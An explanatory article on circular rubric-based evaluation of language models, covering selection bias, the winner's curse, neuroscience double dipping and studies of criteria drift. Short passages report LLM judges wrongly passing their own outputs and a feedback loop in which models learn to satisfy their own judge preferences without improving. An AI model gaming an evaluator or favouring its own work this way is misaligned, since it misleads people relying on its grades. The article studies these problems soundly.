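# Choosing evaluation criteria from the outputs they grade

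## What makes an evaluation circular?

Developers and researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, by giving them prompts and grading their responses, called outputs. Open-ended tasks, such as explaining a diagnosis, have no answer key, so evaluators often grade outputs against a rubric, which is a list of statements, called criteria, that an output can meet or fail. One criterion might be "names a source for each figure". A judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the verdicts are added into a score, usually with some criteria counting for more than others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the method as increasingly popular for benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and for training models by reward. One benchmark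 they study, HealthBench, grades medical chat assistants with 48,562 different criteria.

Reading some outputs first is a natural way to choose evaluation criteria. The evaluation becomes circular when evaluators then use those criteria to score the same outputs.

Suppose a team wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, answers customers' questions better. The team collects 50 answers from each and reads all 100. Someone notices that A gives more examples. Customers like examples, so the team adds "gives examples" to the rubric. A judge then checks the same 100 answers and finds examples in 27 of A's and 18 of B's, so the team reports that A does better.

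An evaluation can be circular even if nobody has cheated and every one of the judge's verdicts is correct. Suppose that chatbots A and B both give examples 45 percent of the time over thousands of answers. In a batch of 50 answers from each, their rates will usually differ by chance. Answers also differ in length, tone, formatting and many other ways, and in most of them one chatbot will be ahead in this batch by luck. The team noticed that A happened to give examples much more often, made that a criterion, and graded the same answers on it. The result was bound to favour A, even though the expected gap on fresh answers is zero.

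"A gives more examples" is a claim about answers nobody has read yet, and it is the claim a customer would pay for. It could turn out to be false even if A gave more examples in these 100 answers.

An evaluation is circular when its selection sample and scoring sample overlap and the analysis does not account for the overlap. Statisticians also call this double dipping. The selection sample is the set of outputs that people or models look at when they write, keep, drop or weight criteria. The scoring sample is the set of outputs that the judge grades with the chosen criteria to produce the reported score.

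The word "ignores" matters in that definition because some overlap is harmless. According to Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using the same data twice distorts the result unless the result is statistically independent of the selection rule when there is no real effect. A team that hides the chatbots' names and keeps the criteria that about half of the 100 answers meet has used the outputs without favouring A or B. But it is easy to assume this independence wrongly. If the team had 80 answers from A and only 20 from B, and kept the criteria with the highest sum of the two pass rates, it would tend to keep criteria on which B had been lucky, because a pass rate based on 20 answers varies more by chance than one based on 80.

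### Four points of entry

Outputs shape a rubric most visibly when the team writes a criterion based on them. This influence is also the hardest to account for afterwards, because nobody has a list of all the criteria the team could have chosen, including the ones it never wrote down.

A team can also write a rubric before any output exists, then keep or drop criteria based on how they perform on the outputs. Psychologists do the same with questionnaires. Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who drops a question because it agrees poorly with the others in the current sample, when another sample from the same population would have led the researcher to keep it. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) reports an example from a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. The American data showed no significant effect when the researchers used the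 scale from the Danish part of the study. The effect became significant after they removed two items that looked unreliable among Americans. The researchers may have had a good reason to remove the items, but they got it from the data they were testing.

Weighting criteria can also make an evaluation circular, even if no criterion is removed. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as a continuous form of selection, in which weights are not limited to zero and one. A team that keeps every criterion but tunes the points therefore has more room to fit chance patterns in the outputs than a team that only selects criteria. In the extreme case, with 100 measurements on each of 100 items, some set of weights will separate two groups perfectly even if both come from the same distribution.

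An evaluator also has to set thresholds, such as whether "gives examples" requires one example or two, and how many points make a pass. Gelman and Loken compare two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each found a significant result with its own cut-offs, and each choice looks defensible by itself.

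### Three problems that circularity is not

A judge may favour its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues measured this bias on tests where a program can check every criterion, such as an instruction to use no commas, so the right verdict was known. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had produced it themselves. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although 97 percent of its verdicts overall were correct. On HealthBench, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Nobody had adapted the criteria in these tests to the outputs being graded, and fresh outputs would not remove the bias. The chatbot team's error, by contrast, would remain even with a flawless judge but fades on fresh outputs.

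Training a system on its evaluator's signal differs from circular evaluation because it changes the outputs to fit the criteria, rather than the criteria to fit the outputs. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models learn to satisfy their own preferences as judges without getting better at the task. Because training changes the system itself, its new outputs will also score well with the same evaluator, and a different evaluator is needed to expose the problem. The two errors can occur together when an evaluator's signals leak into the systems being compared.

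Finally, contamination means that test questions are in a model's training data. Circularity requires only that whoever chose the criteria has seen the answers being graded, so it can arise even with newly written questions. The two problems need different remedies. Pombal and colleagues guarded against contamination by using only programming problems dated after 4 January 2025, which would not help the chatbot team.

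### Double dipping before language models

Koopmans (1949) raised this worry long before chatbots, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, where he listed it among four difficulties that called for new statistical theory. Economists estimate the quantities in a model from data and attach a margin of error to each. If the same data had influenced the choice of model, Koopmans wrote, those margins would lose the direct relation to reliability they have when the model is known in advance to be valid. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) quotes him putting it more bluntly that same year, saying that "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses", even though we know that this affects how far to trust the test.

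By the 1990s, software had made the practice routine. Statistical packages searched dozens of variables for the handful that best predicted an outcome, and analysts then reported how well the model fit as if they had chosen those variables in advance. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, called this "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". In one of Breiman's examples, none of the variables has any effect, but a standard selection rule still keeps about 16 percent of them on average. Its estimate of the resulting model's error is below zero on average, even though the true error can't be negative.

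The most prominent dispute was in brain imaging. A functional MRI scan records activity at roughly 100,000 points in the brain, called voxels. A researcher who thinks a region responds more to faces than to houses may pick out the voxels that did so, average them, and report that the region responds more to faces. Edward Vul and colleagues objected to this kind of selection in studies linking brain activity to emotion and personality, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues raised the same objection about neuroscience more widely. Kriegeskorte's group examined all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them, or 42 percent, at least one analysis used the same data for selection and testing without keeping the selection independent of the test. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell.

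Those counts measure how common the practice was, but they are weak evidence of how many findings were false. Kriegeskorte and colleagues counted a paper if it contained even one circular analysis, whether or not its main claim depended on that analysis, and they had no way to assess how large the distortions were. They therefore did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims. Few people disputed the mechanism itself, but there was disagreement about which practices it affected and how badly.

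Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how badly circular selection can distort results. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the recordings, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier correctly identified which judgment a volunteer was making more than 90 percent of the time. Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When the researchers selected voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy for the judgment task in the real recordings also fell to chance, which showed that the original finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the category of object fell to about 75 percent but stayed significant, so that effect was real, although circular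 selection had inflated it.

This analysis had a separate test set, but that gave no protection because the selection had already used it. Sample splitting works only if the split comes before the reading, so a team that reads all its outputs, writes criteria, and then sets half of the outputs aside for scoring has made the same mistake.

A strict selection rule does not solve the problem either. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B, and located it with a test that corrected for the number of voxels searched. The test compared A with a fourth condition, D, so voxels whose readings under A were high by chance were more likely to be selected. The selected region then showed a significant difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five for a valid test. Neufeld and colleagues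 report that double dipping remains common, and cite surveys in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

### Why good faith is no protection

Gelman and Loken argue that it is harmful to describe this problem as people trying one analysis after another until something works, because researchers who know they didn't do that conclude that the problem is somebody else's. They distinguish four procedures, which can be written using *y* for the data, *T* for the test result and *φ* for all the choices that go into the analysis. In the chatbot example, *φ* is the rubric.

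| Procedure | Notation | The chatbot team's version |
|---|---|---|
| A single possible test | *T*(*y*) | Only one rubric could ever apply |
| A test fixed in advance | *T*(*y*; *φ*) | The team settles the rubric before it sees any output |
| One test that depends on the data | *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)) | The team reads the outputs, writes one rubric and scores once |
| Fishing | *T*(*y*; *φ*<sub>best</sub>(*y*)) | The team scores with many rubrics and reports the most striking result |

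Researchers who are told that their work suffers from multiple comparisons take this as an accusation of fishing, and they truthfully deny it. Their denial does not show that they chose the test in advance, because they may have run only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed. Suppose the chatbot team repeated its whole exercise many times with two identical chatbots. In one repetition B's answers happen to be shorter, and the team adds "is concise". In another A happens to sound warmer, and the team adds "is friendly". Each time it writes one sensible criterion and finds a gap. The p-value for "gives examples" is calculated without considering those other repetitions, so it makes the gap look rarer than it is. Gelman (2016) points out in *The problems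 with p-values are not just with p-values* that one has to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data, not just how many they ran. Publishing only scores, without p-values, hardly helps, because choosing the criterion this way also exaggerates the gap itself.

A p-value is a statement about data that never arose, so researchers who rely on one have already accepted the sort of reasoning used to criticise them for what they would have done in other circumstances. They can still reasonably object to that criticism, and Gelman and Loken grant that it is somewhat paradoxical.

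A second defence is that the hypothesis came first. One of the menstrual-cycle studies reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and its researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific idea. Gelman and Loken believe them, but one scientific idea corresponds to many statistical tests. A result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The hypothesis "A is more helpful than B" is even less specific, and a team could turn it into hundreds of different criteria without feeling that it had changed the question.

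Memory is also little help in detecting circularity. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022), researchers often spread double dipping over months, alternating between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. The same can happen when someone revises a rubric over several rounds of reading outputs.

A criterion chosen after seeing the outputs can still be useful. Gelman and Loken say that the problem would not be huge with large real differences, large samples and precise measurement. If A had given examples in 48 of its 50 answers and B in three, it would hardly matter how the team chose to look for examples. Gelman and Loken also have some sympathy for a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different paper but replies that a paper should report what its authors found. They ask only that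 the researcher drop the claim of statistical significance. Under that condition, the chatbot team may say that A gave more examples in the answers the team read, and that the difference is worth checking on answers it hasn't read.

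## How large a difference can selection draw out of noise?

The chatbot team found examples in 27 of A's 50 answers and 18 of B's, a gap of 18 percentage points. Even two identical chatbots would produce a gap of roughly that size on average if the team had about 20 possible criteria and picked the one that most favoured A.

Chance gaps between identical systems also appear in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a test on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. The site was not told that two of the models submitted to it were identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the better result would have gained 17 points by luck.

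### The noise model

Suppose the team has *K* candidate criteria. For criterion *k*, let *D*<sub>k</sub> be A's pass rate minus B's in this batch of answers. It has two parts:

*D*<sub>k</sub> = *d*<sub>k</sub> + *e*<sub>k</sub>

Here *d*<sub>k</sub> is the real gap, which the team would find if it could grade unlimited fresh answers, and *e*<sub>k</sub> is sampling noise, which depends on which answers happened to be in the batch. The noise averages zero over many batches, so *D*<sub>k</sub> is right on average for a criterion the team chose in advance. The standard deviation of the noise measures its typical size and is called the standard error, written *s*.

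A team that picks the largest *D*<sub>k</sub> tends to pick a large *e*<sub>k</sub> too. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof that, whatever the real gaps are, the measured gap on the chosen criterion is on average at least as large as the real one. Let *c* be the criterion the team chose and *b* the one with the largest real gap. Then *D*<sub>c</sub> is at least *D*<sub>b</sub>, because the team took the largest, and *d*<sub>c</sub> is at most *d*<sub>b</sub>, so *D*<sub>c</sub> − *d*<sub>c</sub> is at least *D*<sub>b</sub> − *d*<sub>b</sub>. The right-hand side is the noise on criterion *b*, which averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen gap is exaggerated, averages zero or more.

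This is called the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions that rank options by estimated value. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports it where developers tune a prompt on benchmark questions and then report the winning prompt's score on those same questions.

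There is a simple ceiling on the exaggeration when no criterion has a real gap. Assume that each *D*<sub>k</sub> follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Then for any positive number *t*:

E[max *D*<sub>k</sub>] ≤ (1/*t*) ln E[exp(*t* max *D*<sub>k</sub>)] ≤ (1/*t*) ln Σ E[exp(*t D*<sub>k</sub>)] = (ln *K*)/*t* + *ts*²/2

The first step holds because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The next holds because the largest of *K* positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the last is a standard formula for the normal distribution. Setting *t* to √(2 ln *K*)/*s* makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

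E[max *D*<sub>k</sub>] ≤ *s*√(2 ln *K*)

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives this proof, which doesn't require the criteria to be independent. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) states a more general version that allows real gaps, in which the expected maximum is at most the largest real gap plus *s*√(2 ln *K*). This version also allows noise that isn't normal, as long as extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Pass rates meet that condition because they are averages of yes-or-no verdicts.

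### Twenty criteria and two identical chatbots

Suppose A and B are the same chatbot under two names. Each gives 50 answers, and each answer has a 50 percent chance of meeting any criterion. A single verdict has a variance of 0.25, so the gap between the two pass rates has a variance of 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 = 0.01. The standard error *s* of the gap is the square root of 0.01, which is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

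With 20 criteria the ceiling is 24.5 points. If the criteria are independent, the exact average is also easy to find. The chance that all *K* noise values fall below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)<sup>K</sup>, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. This leads to the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

E[max *D*<sub>k</sub>] = *s* × *K* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>K−1</sup> d*x*

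For 20 criteria this comes to 1.87 standard errors. The best criterion therefore favours A by 18.7 points on average, though the chatbots are identical.

Most teams would want more than one criterion. If this team keeps the best five criteria, the expected gaps are 18.7, 14.1, 11.3, 9.2 and 7.5 points, and a rubric that weights them equally favours A by 12.1 points. An analyst who ignored the selection would calculate a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points. The gap is 2.7 times that (*z* = 2.7), so the analyst would conclude that chance produces a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. In fact, a rubric chosen this way would pass the usual significance test (*z* above 1.96) more than 80% of the time, even though its expected gap on fresh answers is zero.

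The five-criterion rubric has a smaller false gap than the best single criterion, but it looks more convincing because its *z* is higher than the single criterion's 1.9. Averaging several criteria normally lets their noise cancel. Here the team has picked criteria whose noise all favours A, so much less of it cancels, but the calculated standard error still shrinks as if it cancelled normally. Even if the team drops only the ten criteria least favourable to A, the remaining ten give a gap of 7.7 points and a *z* of 2.4.

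### More criteria, more answers and overlapping criteria

The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, between two identical chatbots on the best criterion. The criteria are independent, and each answer has an even chance of meeting each one.

| Candidate criteria | 50 answers each | 200 answers each | Ceiling, 50 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
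| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 37.2 |

The false gap grows quickly over the first few candidate criteria and slowly after that. Choosing between just two produces a false gap of more than 5 points. Nobody can count the criteria a team might have written, but this matters less because the later growth is slow. With 1,000 candidates instead of 20, the false gap would be less than twice as large.

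Collecting more answers shrinks the false gap, but slowly. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the gap takes four times as many answers. With 20 criteria, the team would need about 17,400 answers from each chatbot to bring the gap below one point.

More answers also don't make the false gap look less significant. The gap and its calculated standard error shrink in proportion, so the five-criterion rubric has an expected *z* of 2.7 whether there are 50 answers or 50,000.

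The same square-root rule applies when people select systems rather than criteria. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the top score on each of 14 language-model benchmarks was due to luck. The estimates ran from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

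Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured larger errors in an experiment where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the model's accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In the later rounds, the excess relative to the starting instructions averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. From the 16-item figure, the square-root rule predicts 6.8 points with 64 items and 3.4 with 256, which is close to the first measurement but twice the second. An exact match would be surprising, because every round used the same items and some rewrites really were better than others.

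A team can also reduce noise by giving both chatbots the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that models with similar accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of the noise that comes from which questions were drawn. If A's and B's verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the worked example falls from 10 to 7.1 points, and the best of 20 criteria favours A by 13.2 points. The remaining noise comes mostly from variation in each chatbot's answers to the same question.

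Criteria may overlap. "Gives examples" and "illustrates the main point" will often pass or fail together, so a team that uses both has fewer than two independent chances of a lucky result. In an example from Smith and Winkler, which Ben-Haim reproduces, two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the estimate for the option that looks better is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high only half the time and there is no bias.

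Hu and Tang handle this by splitting the noise into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. Selection can exploit only the second part, so if every pair of criteria has correlation *ρ*, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the best of 20 from 18.7 points to 13.2, and the five-criterion rubric from 12.1 to 8.6. It also raises the rubric's correct standard error from 4.5 points to 7.7, because correlated criteria cancel less of each other's noise, and *z* drops to 1.1. An analyst who wrongly treated the five criteria as independent would get a *z* of 1.9.

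*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited language models that graded essays on several traits, and found that each judge's scores on different traits had an average correlation between 0.48 and 0.79. It attributes most of this to the essays, because a good essay tends to be good in several ways. The reason doesn't matter for sampling noise, since a batch that happens to contain more good answers will raise several pass rates at once. With correlations in that range, the best of 20 criteria would show a false gap of 8.6 to 13.5 points. Broad essay traits probably overlap more than narrow criteria such as "names a source for each figure", so the false gap for a typical rubric may lie between that range and the 18.7 points expected if criteria were independent. Some criteria, such as "is concise" and "covers every exception", are negatively correlated, which makes the winner's curse worse.

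### Bias and excess spread

So far the team has looked for criteria that favour A. It might do this deliberately if it built A, or without noticing if it expected A to win. Another team might have no favourite and want criteria that separate the two chatbots, whichever scores higher. The table compares these approaches for identical chatbots, 20 independent criteria and a standard error of 10 points.

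| How the team chooses one criterion | Average gap, A minus B | Average size of the gap in either direction | Chance of a false significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0 | 8.0 points | 5% |
| Largest gap in A's favour | 18.7 points | 18.7 points | 40% |
| Largest gap in either direction | 0 | 21.7 points | 64% |

Selecting criteria that favour A biases the measured gap towards A. If 100 teams did this, their average result would still favour A by about 18.7 points, and combining their reports would make the false finding look more certain.

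Selecting for separation leaves the average gap at zero, because A and B are equally likely to benefit. But large false gaps become much more common, and a team is more likely to report a false winner than if it had favoured A, because it will accept a chance gap in either direction. A rubric of five such criteria is less extreme, because some will favour A and others B, but it still shows a false significant gap about one time in four. Combining the reports of 100 teams would cancel this error, but that doesn't help a customer who reads only one report.

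Xu and colleagues describe a similar exaggeration of the gaps between scores on leaderboards. Among equally good models, those near the top tend to have scores that are too high, and those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low. The average score across all the models can be right even when the differences between them are mostly noise.

### When the differences are real

Identical chatbots are the worst case. If one criterion has a real gap far larger than the noise, the team will choose it in almost any batch, so luck has little influence. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They varied the true value of one candidate and left the other 99 at zero. In each of 2,000 datasets, they picked the candidate with the largest observed value and calculated an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval, a range that should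 contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

| Signal | True value of one candidate, in standard errors | Equivalent gap when *s* is 10 points | Intervals that contained the winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 points | 0.85% |
| Medium | 3.5 | 35 points | 77.9% |
| Strong | 7 | 70 points | 88.8% |

With no signal, the interval contained the truth in 17 of the 2,000 datasets (0.85 percent), close to what theory predicts. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the winning value, so it contains zero only if all 100 candidates are below 1.645 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6 percent. For the chatbot team's 20 criteria, the same calculation gives 36 percent.

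When the signal is strong, the ordinary interval is nearly right and needs no correction. But even the "medium" signal here is a 35-point gap between two chatbots, which would be obvious to most people who read the answers. Teams usually build rubrics to compare systems that are much closer.

The average also combines two very different situations. In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4. The ordinary interval contained the winner's true value 93.6 percent of the time when that candidate won, but never when one of the others won by luck.

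The exaggeration shrinks gradually as the real gaps grow. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original paper that had made the exaggeration look too small. In the units of the chatbot example, three criteria with no real gaps produce an exaggeration of 8.5 points. If the real gaps are −10, 0 and 10 points, the exaggeration is 5.4 points. It falls to 2.1 points when the outer gaps are ±20 points and to 0.7 when they are ±30.

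More often, many criteria have modest real gaps. Hu and Tang model such candidates by letting the real differences vary too, with standard deviation *τ*. If the real gaps average zero and the noise is independent, the real share of the winner's measured gap is, on average, *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²). If *τ* and *s* are both 10 points, the best of 20 criteria will show a gap of about 26 points, half of it real. If *τ* is 20 points instead, the measured gap will be about 42 points, four-fifths of it real. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test items, between 1 and 51 percent of the winning rewrite's advantage over the average rewrite was real.

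A criterion with an exaggerated gap can still be the right one to choose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in a winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from not choosing the option that is truly best. Regret depends only on which option someone picks, and in the paper's simulations, picking the highest raw estimate kept regret low. If the team wants the criterion on which A's real lead is largest, and has measured all the candidate criteria equally well, the one with the largest gap in the batch is a sensible choice. That gap is still a poor estimate of the difference customers will see.

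## What changes when people or models write criteria after reading the outputs?

So far the chatbot team has picked from criteria that already existed. People often write criteria as they read the outputs, much as social scientists build a codebook (a list of labels) from the texts they study, and the reading changes their idea of a good output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. The paper calls the resulting changes criteria drift.

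Nine people who had built products with language models used EvalGen on a set of 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo's usual task was to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things in each tweet. EvalGen suggested criteria, and the participants edited them and marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then kept the version of each check that agreed best with their marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

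Five of the nine showed both kinds of drift. They wanted new criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they changed the meaning of criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that every item the model picked out should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass an output if most of its items were proper nouns.

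Adding criteria after reading outputs is easy to defend. Two participants graded between 5 and 10 outputs before choosing any criteria, and one said this had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A third participant, who had skipped this step, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. If one output in five has a certain fault, a reader has a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 20 outputs, but only a 67 percent chance in five.

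Loosening a criterion is more doubtful. Suppose the model picks out three items per tweet and each has an 80 percent chance of being a proper noun. If all three must be proper nouns, 51 percent of outputs pass. If two are enough, 90 percent pass, although the model hasn't improved. New outputs would also pass 90 percent of the time, so this rise doesn't disappear on new outputs as a gap due to luck does. Whether the looser criterion is an improvement depends on how much users mind an occasional mistake, which can't be determined from the outputs.

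Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. That is a strong conclusion from nine people in short sessions. Participants also usually glanced over all 100 outputs before opening EvalGen, so the study can't show what criteria they would have written without seeing any.

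In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human help. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks, built from human-chosen criteria, caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49 percent. Both sets wrongly failed 39 percent of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, each tool caught 33 percent of the bad outputs. Human input seems to have helped with the product descriptions, but the research team graded all the outputs and also chose EvalGen's criteria, so EvalGen's advantage could be smaller on new outputs.

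### Experts, lay users and models

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected criteria from people who had seen no outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five people who had received nutrition advice, five mathematics teachers and five people who had received help learning mathematics. Five language models also wrote criteria: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Claude 3.5.

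Each field had three scenarios, such as advising a woman with Crohn's disease or giving a hint to a student stuck on an equation. Participants spent about 10 minutes on each scenario writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three outputs, each from a different model, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding more. The five models went through the same two steps.

The table shows the average number of criteria per person or model on some of the topics. The number before the arrow counts criteria written from the prompt, and the number after it counts criteria added or revised after reading outputs. A smaller second number therefore doesn't mean that anyone deleted a criterion.

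| Topic | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: easy to understand | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: layout | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: asks follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: managing the diet | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.2 → 1.4 | 3.6 → 8.2 |
| Mathematics: layout | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
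| Mathematics: how to give hints | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 2.0 → 0.4 |
| Mathematics: correct concepts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 4.2 → 2.2 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether advice was easy to understand before reading any, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their total across all topics rose only from 22.4 to 25.6, so reading mainly changed what they wrote about. Lay users already had criteria about layout before reading. The models wrote fewer criteria after reading, and in mathematics their total fell by about a third, from 25.8 to 17.6.

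People often reacted to what was missing or wrong in the outputs. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an output recommended them. A teacher asked for a step that an explanation had skipped, and a lay user asked for a calorie threshold. The models mostly required what the outputs already contained. After an output told a student to multiply both sides of an equation by 4, one model wrote a criterion that the response should identify this step.

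Experts and models sometimes wrote opposite criteria. In one nutrition scenario, a model wrote that the response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wrote that it should avoid the term. A teacher wrote that a hint should stop after the first step, but a model's criterion required a breakdown of the later steps. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had only brief instructions, so a current model told to look for omissions might do better. Three of the five models had also produced the outputs, and bias toward their own work may have made them less critical.

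The criteria written by experts, lay users and models became more alike after they read the outputs, because all of them wrote about features the outputs contained. For example, after one output began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that a response should make this clear right away. Before seeing any outputs, dietitians already wanted responses to state a cereal's sugar content, but a model wrote a similar criterion only after an output had done this.

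This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because everyone read the same three outputs for a scenario, and anything unusual about those outputs could have influenced them all in the same direction. It would be stronger evidence if five dietitians had each read different outputs and arrived at the same criterion.

### Drift or overfitting

Szymanski and colleagues leave open whether they observed real criteria drift or overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data so closely that it does poorly on new data. They suggest that people naturally revise their standards when they see new evidence, and that people who see the same evidence tend to revise them in the same direction. They worry about this more for experts than for lay users, because an expert's role is to apply the standards of their profession, while a lay user's is to react to what they see.

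The study couldn't answer the question because it didn't test the criteria on other outputs or check whether they made scores more reliable. No group spent the second period with only the prompt, so some of the later criteria may have come from having 15 more minutes to think. With three outputs, the criteria also depend heavily on chance, because a fault that affects one output in five has a 49 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the three.

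Both research teams compare their problem to grading in schools. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update a rubric as they discover common errors, and then regrade, while Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to write the rubric before reading any student work. A teacher who revises a rubric and applies it to the whole class has held everyone to the same standard, though the rubric could still happen to suit a favourite student. The teacher may not need to predict how well the rubric would work on other essays, but the chatbot team does need to predict, because its customers will read other answers.

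### Hiring criteria that fit the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested whether people redefine merit to suit a candidate they already favour. In one experiment, evaluators read about a man or a woman applying to be a police chief, who was either streetwise or well educated. Evaluators gave more importance to whichever strengths the man had, although they didn't think he had more of either quality than a woman with the same file.

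In another experiment, evaluators committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. Management Issues' *Moving goal posts and gender discrimination* reported the research as evidence that failing to set clear criteria at the start of recruitment can disadvantage women.

The original samples were small, and the effect on hiring criteria has not held up well. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, 2020) reported a large new study that combined materials from the police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Overall, the applicant's sex had no effect on the hiring criteria. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective set criteria that favoured women, the opposite of the original result. Male evaluators also preferred female applicants by about an eighth of a standard deviation, although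 184 of the 194 researchers who made forecasts had expected them to prefer men.

Attitudes may have changed since 2005, and some participants may have guessed what the study was about. Either way, the 2005 experiments are poor evidence of how often evaluators bend criteria today. Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance, so that result remains untested in hiring.

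The team did find support for prior commitment in a different setting, by reanalysing a large 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, one of its members. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies comparing day care with care at home. One had assigned children at random, and another had used statistical matching. Participants tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared among those who had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results.

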